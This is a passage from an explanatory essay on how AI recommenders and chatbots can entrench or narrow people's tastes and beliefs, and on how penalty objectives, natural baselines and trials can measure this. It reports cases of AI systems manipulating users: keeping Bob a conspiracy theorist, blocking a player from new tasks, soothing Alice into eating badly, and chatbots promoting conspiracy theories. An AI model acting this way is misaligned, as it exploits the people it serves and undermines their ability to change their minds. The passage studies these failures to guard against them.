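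The combined objective does much worse. With equal weights, keeping her on football earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 points per step. Letting her change and showing her cooking earns 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 points, so the recommender gains nothing by letting her change. If she clicks a little more predictably as a football fan, training will favor keeping her on football. Stopping her halfway, at a taste of (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length as the others, and showing her matching content earns even more, 1 + 0.71 + 0.71 = 2.42 points.

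The score for initial tastes causes this problem. Without it, keeping her on football earns 1 point, stopping her halfway earns 1.71 and letting her change earns 2. A designer worried about entrenchment should therefore leave that score out, or at least give it much less weight than the score for natural tastes.

Even then, the penalty misses narrowing. Suppose the viewer would have kept her love of football and come to like cooking as well, so that her natural taste is (1,1). A football video scores 1 by both her current taste and her natural taste, so the distance between the scores is 0. The service has kept her from acquiring an interest, but it incurs no penalty because she would have enjoyed the football anyway.

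Scaling every taste to the same length helps a little. The natural taste becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the distance is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. But the distance is above zero only because scaling always weakens the old interests when a new one is added. The penalty is for showing football to someone who would have liked it a bit less, not for the missing interest in cooking. This problem could not have appeared with the simulated users, because a single point on a circle can't represent a broad taste when anyone who likes what lies at one point dislikes what lies opposite.

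Carroll and colleagues note that designers can substitute other distances for theirs. To detect narrowing, a designer could add a comparison of variety, using the effective number of topics. The user model can predict what the viewer would choose from a menu that offers every topic equally, both with her actual taste and with her natural one. If $N^\pi$ and $N^{\text{nat}}$ are the effective numbers of topics in these choices, the extra penalty is

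$$\max\left(0,\; N^{\text{nat}} - N^\pi\right)$$

This penalty is zero unless her taste is narrower than it would have been. The table shows the penalties for keeping the viewer on football, assuming she divides her choices in proportion to her tastes.

| Taste she would have developed | Distance | Distance with scaled tastes | Penalty for lost variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football only (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
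| Cooking only (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both (1,1) | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |

The designer needs both penalties, because the count of topics doesn't show that football has kept out cooking if the viewer would have had only one interest either way. The count also depends on the choice rule. With $\beta = 4$, a viewer with the taste (1,0) picks football 98% of the time from an even menu, and her effective number is 1.09. With $\beta = 1$, she picks it only 73% of the time, her effective number rises to 1.79, and the penalty falls from 0.91 to 0.21. Erratic choices make people's tastes look broader than they are, so setting $\beta$ too low in the model leads to an underestimate of narrowing.

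### Which version of the person should judge?

The three scores in the training objective measure how three versions of the user would value the same content. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* treats each version's viewpoint as a complete objective and compares these objectives with several others. Four of its eight objectives matter most for entrenchment. In simplified notation, $R_\theta(a)$ is the value that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ places on the system's action $a$, and the system acts for $H$ steps.

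The example of Bob shows how they differ. Bob returns to his natural state after any step in which he isn't shown a conspiracy theory. In that state, he values being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he values them at 100 and −100 respectively. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, and it runs for ten steps.

**Initial reward** judges every action by the state the person was in at the start:

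$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t)\right]$$

A conspiracy theory at every step earns 1,000 points and doing nothing loses 1,000, which leads to reward lock-in. If he recovered for some other reason, the system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, regardless of what he now wanted. Asking him again periodically may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories as long as the system keeps him in that state.

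The same objective can also stop someone from trying anything new. In the paper's example, a player in the cooking game Overcooked at first enjoys only delivering finished soups. Each job he does makes him like it more, and putting one onion in a pot would move his preference halfway toward that job. A robot teammate that maximizes his initial reward has a reason to block his way to the onions, even when he is walking past them anyway and using one would raise the team's score. Blocking him narrows his preferences, much as a feed does when it never offers someone a cooking video.

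**Natural-shifts reward** judges each action by the states the person would probably have been in at that moment if the system had done nothing:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(a_t)\right]$$

Left alone, Bob would be a conspiracy theorist at the first step and his natural self at the other nine. The best plan is therefore to show him one theory and then stop, which earns 100 + 9 × 10 = 190 points and lets him recover, though one step late. Showing him nine more theories would bring the total down to −800.

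This protection depends on when the baseline starts. If the system makes a new plan at every step and predicts natural change from Bob's present state, he is always at the first step of the plan, so one more theory is always the best choice and he never recovers. The paper's results for repeated planning confirm this. A designer who uses this objective should predict natural change from a fixed date, such as the day the person signed up.

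Natural-shifts reward also doesn't forbid influence. In an example that the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. He would keep this ambition if left alone. The objective uses the preferences he would have had without influence, so it favors pushing him into poetry, even though this changes him and he ends up hating it.

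**The constraint of no influence** lets the system maximize what the person wants at each moment, but only if it leaves the development of their cognitive states, $\xi^\theta$, exactly as probable as it would have been under inaction:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

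Even one conspiracy theory at the start would delay Bob's recovery, so the system has to leave him alone. This constraint rules out entrenchment and narrowing by definition, as long as the designer knows what would have happened if the system had done nothing and the cognitive state includes the beliefs and tastes in question.

**Improvement judged by every possible self** allows influence, but gives a veto to every state that the person could reach. If $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total value of policy $\pi$ in the judgment of state $\theta$, the policy has to satisfy

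$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

The system chooses a policy, from those that pass, that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. Bob's natural self would veto every conspiracy theory, even though the system might be preventing that self from existing. This veto helps against entrenchment because it gives a say to the person who would have changed their mind.

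But the veto doesn't prevent narrowing. The viewer who likes only football and the one who likes football and cooking would both prefer a football feed to no feed, so neither objects. The football feed also passes the second test, because adding cooking videos would make it worse for the viewer who likes only football.

| Objective | What the system does with Bob | A feed that keeps the viewer on football when she would also have come to like cooking |
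|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Shows him a theory at every step | Preferred |
| Natural-shifts reward | Shows him one theory, then stops | As good as any mix of the two |
| No influence | Leaves him alone | Forbidden |
| Every possible self | Leaves him alone | Allowed |

### Why strict objectives often permit only inaction

The no-influence constraint is the only one of these objectives that handles both cases, but it also forbids nearly everything else. In all five of the paper's worked examples, it leads to inaction (in the clickbait example, inaction means showing ordinary news). Doing nothing is often the only policy certain to satisfy the constraint, because its definition of influence covers even tiny or welcome effects. If Assistant B's recipes made Tom slightly more cheerful, and so slightly more willing to listen to his sister, the constraint would forbid them.

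The veto leads to inaction in four of the five examples, for a different reason. An action must be acceptable to the person in every state they could reach, so each additional state adds a possible objection, and one strong objection blocks the action. In one example, an AI trainer can nudge a woman called Diana to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but she does once she has exercised. The tired Diana vetoes them, so she stays on the couch. Her values are numerically identical to Bob's, though many people would approve of nudging her and hardly anyone would approve of showing Bob conspiracy theories. The paper concludes that no general formula using only these numbers can reliably handle both cases correctly.

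The veto allows the system to act when a person's possible selves agree. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor would all prefer either one to staying stuck. The system may therefore encourage either choice. The constraint of no influence would forbid this, because Taylor would have stayed undecided without the system.

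### Limits instead of weights

A penalty is softer than the constraint because it allows the system some influence if the reward is large enough, but its weight is hard to choose. Suppose a system earns whatever Bob's current self thinks its actions are worth, and loses $\beta$ points for every step at which his state differs from its natural course. Keeping him a conspiracy theorist for ten steps earns 1,000 points before the penalty, and his state differs at nine of those steps. Leaving him alone earns −100 + 9 × 10 = −10. The system will let him recover only if $\beta$ is more than 1,010/9, or about 112. The required weight increases with how much Bob enjoys the theories, so the people who most like being kept as they are need the heaviest penalty.

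Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights can be narrow. Designers often start with a high weight, under which the system does nothing, and lower it until the system behaves as they want. If the steps are too large, they may go straight from a system that does nothing to one that does harm.

Lindner and colleagues also point out that a weight corresponds to an implicit limit on the deviation. It may be easier to state the limit directly. A music service could require that the share of users who take up a new genre in their first year be no more than two percentage points below the share in a control group. Product managers and regulators can understand and debate this rule more easily than a weight of 112. The service could train its recommender using the user model's predictions and then check the limit with real listeners, because the model may underestimate the deviation.

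A large predicted deviation can also prompt human review instead of an automatic deduction. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a system with a high penalty could request feedback from its designer, and Carroll and colleagues propose flagging for investigation any recommender that shifts tastes unusually. To check for entrenchment, the reviewer would need a list of the interests or changes of mind that the model predicted but that never happened.

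## Where comparison with natural change gives the wrong answer

Even a reviewer who knew exactly how a user would have changed without an AI system could draw the wrong conclusion from the comparison. AI may already have shaped the friends and newspapers that would have changed the user's mind. The system may have prevented a change for the worse or caused one for the better. Or the user may have asked the system to keep their beliefs or tastes as they were.

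### When AI has already shaped the baseline

A control group shows how people change without one system, but its members still read articles that other people wrote with AI and talk to friends who use chatbots. Leaving a system doesn't undo its effects either, since people who switched off X's algorithm probably kept following accounts they had found through it.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how this could affect a whole society. Language models learn people's beliefs from what people write and how they rate the models' answers. The models repeat these beliefs to users, whose later writing and ratings help train the next models. The researchers suspect that this loop leads to what they call lock-in, where opinions become less varied until one set of beliefs dominates and is hard to dislodge, even if it is false.

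Their mathematical model has one AI and $N-1$ users, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each user makes a new measurement, which contains some random error. The users tell the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines their beliefs and tells everyone the result, and each user combines this with their own measurements. Their mistake is to treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told it themselves. They therefore count their own evidence twice, report their inflated confidence to the AI, and count it again when it comes back:

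$$q^{\text{user}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\, q^{\text{AI}}_t \qquad q^{\text{AI}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_1 (N-1)\, q^{\text{user}}_t$$

Here $q$ is how sure a user or the AI is, and $p$ is how sure they should be based on their own measurements. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means taking the other's belief at face value.

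The confidence a user passes on returns two rounds later, multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh the early errors and everyone approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round. The random errors of the first rounds then outweigh everything that comes later, and the probability that the group settles on the true value is zero.

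With 100 users, weights of 0.1 put the group exactly at the threshold. If both weights are 0.12, the factor is 1.44, and recycled confidence grows to about 38 times its original size after ten trips around the loop. If both are 0.08, the factor is 0.64, and recycled confidence shrinks to about 1% of its original size after ten trips.

Qiu and colleagues note that the condition doesn't automatically hold for millions of users, because people tend to trust large groups less. Fact-checking works against lock-in, and so does anything a model can work out without learning it from people. The proof doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. The average of 100 independent measurements is usually close to the truth, so a locked-in group could be nearly right. Lock-in is more dangerous when the early errors are all in the same direction, as when everyone saw the same misleading headline, since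 later evidence can no longer correct them.

Giving everyone a personal AI would not necessarily help. Qiu and colleagues expect it to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. With a single user, however, the factor is $\lambda_1\lambda_2$, so at least one of the weights would have to be more than 1 for this to happen. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 writers who shared an AI. Their writing lost variety faster if the AI also learned from it, but stronger personalization preserved more of the differences between writers. After 200 steps, the measure of variety was 0.171 with full personalization and 0.057 with none. An auditor who tracked only the variety of opinion across society might therefore approve of personal assistants that kept every user's opinions from changing.

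### Evidence for a loop between people and models

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played a trusted authority. In each round, it read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the others then revised their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In the debate over whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, the average moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 over 200 rounds.

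The simulated people were told to trust the authority and never received outside evidence, so the simulation can't show whether a locked-in society would reject such evidence. Language models are also poor substitutes for people here. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who had read Reddit comments on disputed topics. None of the models reproduced people's initial opinions, and none reproduced how those opinions changed when the model had to start from an opinion it had generated itself. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that people change their beliefs less than the models simulating them. Real opinions would therefore probably converge more slowly than the simulated ones, if they converged at all.

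For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. They then measured how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts, $u$ and $v$, usually were:

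$$D = 1 - \frac{\ln \mathbb{E}\left[\,|T| / |T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\ln |T|}$$

$|T|$ is the size of the whole tree and $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest branch containing both concepts. $D$ is 1 if users' concepts have nothing in common and 0 if they are all the same. In a tree of 5.4 million concepts, $D$ is about 0.7 if two concepts typically share a branch that holds 1% of the tree.

The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a loss after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant,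 and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

This is weak evidence for lock-in. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on more recent human writing, and people may use it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. The logs also record what people typed, not what they believed. Someone who asks only about abortion for a month uses a narrow range of concepts but may be changing her mind.

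### Why a trial can understate entrenchment

Suppose the loop is real and has reached Tom's town. Many of his neighbors use assistants like Assistant A, and the local paper prints letters that these assistants helped to write. Without an assistant of his own, Tom would now fall only to 0.60, whereas in a town without AI he would have fallen to 0.43. A trial in his town compares 0.70 with 0.60, so it misses most of the effect:

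$$\underbrace{0.70 - 0.43}_{\text{all of AI's influence}} = \underbrace{(0.70 - 0.60)}_{\text{what the trial finds}} + \underbrace{(0.60 - 0.43)}_{\text{what it misses}}$$

If the whole town were locked in at 0.70, the trial would find no influence at all.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes a similar argument about teenagers' mental health. In most trials, participants give up social media while nearly all their friends keep using it, so the results don't show what would happen if everyone gave it up. Felton recommends randomly assigning whole groups instead of individuals, and he suggests the same for studying widespread access to generative AI.

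The trial's result can also be an overestimate. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups that also included people balanced creativity and diversity better. If contact with other people's AI use exposes Tom to more ideas, he could change his mind faster than he would in a town without AI.

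One warning sign is a control group that changes less with each new trial, even though the evidence it receives is as good as before. Another is that people who don't use AI change less if their friends do. Excluding everyone with such friends can skew the control group. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) excluded researchers whose co-authors used AI, and those who remained were probably less well connected in general. Random assignment avoids this problem. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) compared two groups of patients without access to a chatbot. One group saw physicians who also treated patients with access, and the other saw physicians who didn't. The two groups' outcomes did not differ significantly, so the chatbot had probably not affected the control group through the physicians.

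Releasing an AI tool in some places before others can give researchers a baseline less affected by AI. In 2023, the petition website Change.org made an AI writing tool fully available in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found that access to the tool made petitions 23% more similar to one another. Whole countries got the tool at once, so this comparison can include effects that spread from one writer to another. But people in all four countries could already use ChatGPT, so the comparison measures only what the new tool added. The tool also wrote many of the petitions, so their similarity doesn't mean that the petitioners' opinions had become more alike.

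Records from before a system's release show what happened without it, but the world may have changed since for other reasons. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested for a change in posting at ChatGPT's release and at 66 earlier dates. It found changes of similar size before ChatGPT existed. Relative to comparable communities, one type of community had been gaining about 11% more posts a year, and another had been losing about 18% a year. Anyone who repeats the WildChat analysis could run a similar check at dates when no version changed.

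A company could also keep a fixed reference group whose members agree to go without its chatbot for several years. The volunteers would be unusual people, so the company should recruit more than it needs and choose the group from them at random. Members would still live among people who use AI. A closer test of the lock-in hypothesis would give one random group a model that never learns from new human data and another group a model that is regularly updated.

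For a product that nobody has used yet, the best of these options is to release it in some randomly chosen towns or regions a year or more before others. Chatbots are already everywhere, and no group remains free of their influence, so an auditor should describe a trial's result as the effect of one person's use and use old records as a rough check on how much people changed before chatbots.

### When natural change is for the worse

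A natural baseline describes how people would change by default, and that sometimes includes coming to believe false things. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a week of a gunman's attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard that the attack was staged, and 11% believed it. An assistant that kept its users from adopting this false belief would receive the same penalty as one that kept Tom from learning about the accident figures.

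In ordinary times this drift is slow. Williams, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories*, surveyed 498 Australians and New Zealanders up to seven times between March and September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. About 91% of the variation in belief in ten conspiracy theories was between individuals, and only 9% was change within the same person. For each theory, a few people became lasting believers, and about as many stopped believing.

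Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 20 would naturally start to believe a theory over a year and 20 would stop. If AI influence prevented both changes, the average would stay the same, so an average can hide both useful and harmful prevention.

| What the chatbot does | People who start believing | People who stop | People kept from changing | Believers compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
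| Prevents people from starting | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 fewer |
| Prevents people from stopping | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 more |
| Prevents both | 0 | 0 | 40 | No difference |

The first two chatbots receive the same penalty for keeping people from changing, although most people would want the first and not the second. Comparing averages would not detect the third. The remedy is to count separately how many people in each group start and how many stop. These counts show which change is missing.

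Costello, Rabb and colleagues have some evidence that a chatbot can prevent this kind of drift. In the days after the Trump shooting, people who suspected a conspiracy discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who had discussed something else. Two months later, another gunman was found near Trump. Those who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of the comparison group of believing that most people would never learn the truth about this incident. Nobody could have held that belief before the incident, so the chatbot seems to have kept some people from forming it. But a similar follow-up after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk found no significant effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

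### When the system improves on natural change

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) provide a clear case of influence that many people would welcome but that a natural baseline penalizes. They asked US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. An AI summarized each person's belief as a statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who rated it at least 50 stayed in the study.

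The researchers then assigned 903 people at random. Some discussed their theory with GPT-5.2, which countered it with evidence. Others received a single message tailored to their belief, and a control group talked to the AI about an unrelated subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone then rated the statement again.

| | Average fall in belief, in points | People who went from above 50 to below it |
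|---|---|---|
| Conversation about the theory | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Single message | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Unrelated conversation | 1.4 | 1.5% |

The conversation's natural penalty is therefore about 13 points, or 0.13 on the scale for Tom's belief. That is about half the penalty Assistant A receives for ten weeks of agreement. More people dropped out of the conversation group than out of the other groups, but the effect was still about 12.5 points when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind. The participants had volunteered for online surveys, so they may not include the most committed believers.

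Harmful influence can be as strong as helpful influence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 1,092 people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued either for the theory or against it. Arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, but the difference in size was not statistically significant. A penalty strong enough to stop the chatbot from promoting the theory would also stop it from arguing against the theory.

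The simplest remedy is to report two numbers, one for how far people are from their natural course and one for how much closer they have moved to the facts. A large deviation together with more accurate beliefs is a sign of useful influence. In Tom's case, Assistant A would do badly on both. A chatbot that explained the accident figures and brought him down to 0.20 would have a penalty of 0.23 for deviation but a good score for accuracy.

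### When people ask to be kept steady

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* opens with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget this and order fast food. In a second version, the assistant learns that Alice is more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health than if it keeps encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is happy about it.

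Suppose she ate fast food once a week when she made her request, and that three months later, without an assistant, she would be eating it four times a week.

| What the assistant does | Fast-food meals per week | Penalty from the static baseline | Penalty from the natural baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, as she first asked | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Orders whatever she asks for now | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Soothes her worries | 5 | 4 | 1 |

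Under the natural baseline, the assistant that keeps its promise gets the largest penalty, and the one that soothes Alice's worries scores better. The static baseline is the right one here because Alice chose her starting point as the standard. A designer can recognize such cases because the person asked for the limit in advance. The remedy is to use a static baseline for that subject from the date of the request, and the natural baseline for everything else.

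The paper's example of a therapy chatbot shows why the request matters. Its user, Charlie, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the chatbot learns what he wants, and it keeps encouraging patterns he would otherwise have come to question. Like Alice's assistant, the chatbot holds him to his earlier preferences, but Charlie never asked it to keep him from changing his mind.

It's still unclear what the assistant should do when Alice changes her mind. She may be giving in to the temptation she foresaw, or her doctor may have told her she no longer needs the diet. Giving every possible Alice a veto could leave the assistant doing nothing. It would help to ask her at the start what should release her from the promise, and to agree on an end date and a waiting period. The paper makes a similar but more general suggestion, to let people state which changes in their own preferences they would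 want.

### Consent, accuracy and openness to evidence

Consent, accuracy and openness to evidence could each help distinguish support from entrenchment, but using any of them requires a judgment that comparison with natural change was meant to avoid.

Relying on consent requires a judgment about which version of a person has authority. Bob's consent to more conspiracy theories means little if the system made him a conspiracy theorist. Consent means more if the person gives it before the influence starts and confirms it after some time away from the system. Useful influence can still work when people are asked first. In another experiment in *Just the Facts*, the researchers told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for those who weren't told, although the experiment could have missed a difference of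 a few points. Being told about persuasion is less than agreeing to it, but the result suggests the effect doesn't depend on secrecy.

Judging accuracy requires someone to decide what is true, so it can't help with tastes. For beliefs, the experiments suggest accuracy is worth checking. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told the AI to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by only 3.8 points. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief it produced when promoting conspiracy theories dropped from 11.9 points to 4.6, but it debunked them about as well as before.

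But true statements can still mislead, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the chatbots that argued for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. An auditor therefore has to check the accuracy of both the statements and the conclusion people reach from them.

Openness to evidence requires the weakest assumption, that people should remain able to respond to good reasons. An auditor can test it without deciding whether the person's present belief is right. But as with narrow searches, people can hold a false belief and still be open to evidence. After Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had persuaded people to believe in a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started, so these people would have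 passed an evidence probe.

Some people also have good reasons to be less open for a while. A recovering gambler may not want to hear even a clever argument for one more bet. For Alice, a fair test is whether the assistant would respond to the kind of evidence she said should release her, such as new advice from her doctor.

| Influence | Consent | Accuracy | Openness to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
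| Assistant A agrees with Tom | He didn't ask to be kept from changing his mind | Fails | Needs a probe |
| A chatbot debunks a conspiracy theory | Only if the person agreed to it beforehand | Passes if the conclusion is sound | Needs a probe |
| A chatbot promotes a false theory with true facts | No | The statements pass, the conclusion fails | May pass |
| An assistant refuses to order Alice's fast food | Yes, from Alice at the time of her request | Doesn't settle the matter | Passes if new medical advice can release her |

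No single criterion gives a sensible answer in every row. Accuracy is most useful for beliefs someone can check, and consent for tastes and habits. Openness is most useful where people disagree about the facts, because both sides can accept it as a test.

It is safer to leave the measured deviation as it is and record separately why it might be acceptable than to build the criteria into the penalty. If the penalty were waived whenever the user had consented, training would reward the system for obtaining consent, perhaps by asking Bob just after he has watched a conspiracy video. Waiving it for true statements would similarly reward misleading people with selected facts. With a separate record, a reviewer who accepts Alice's request can approve the refusals, and one who thinks she has the right to change her mind can still see how much the assistant held her back.
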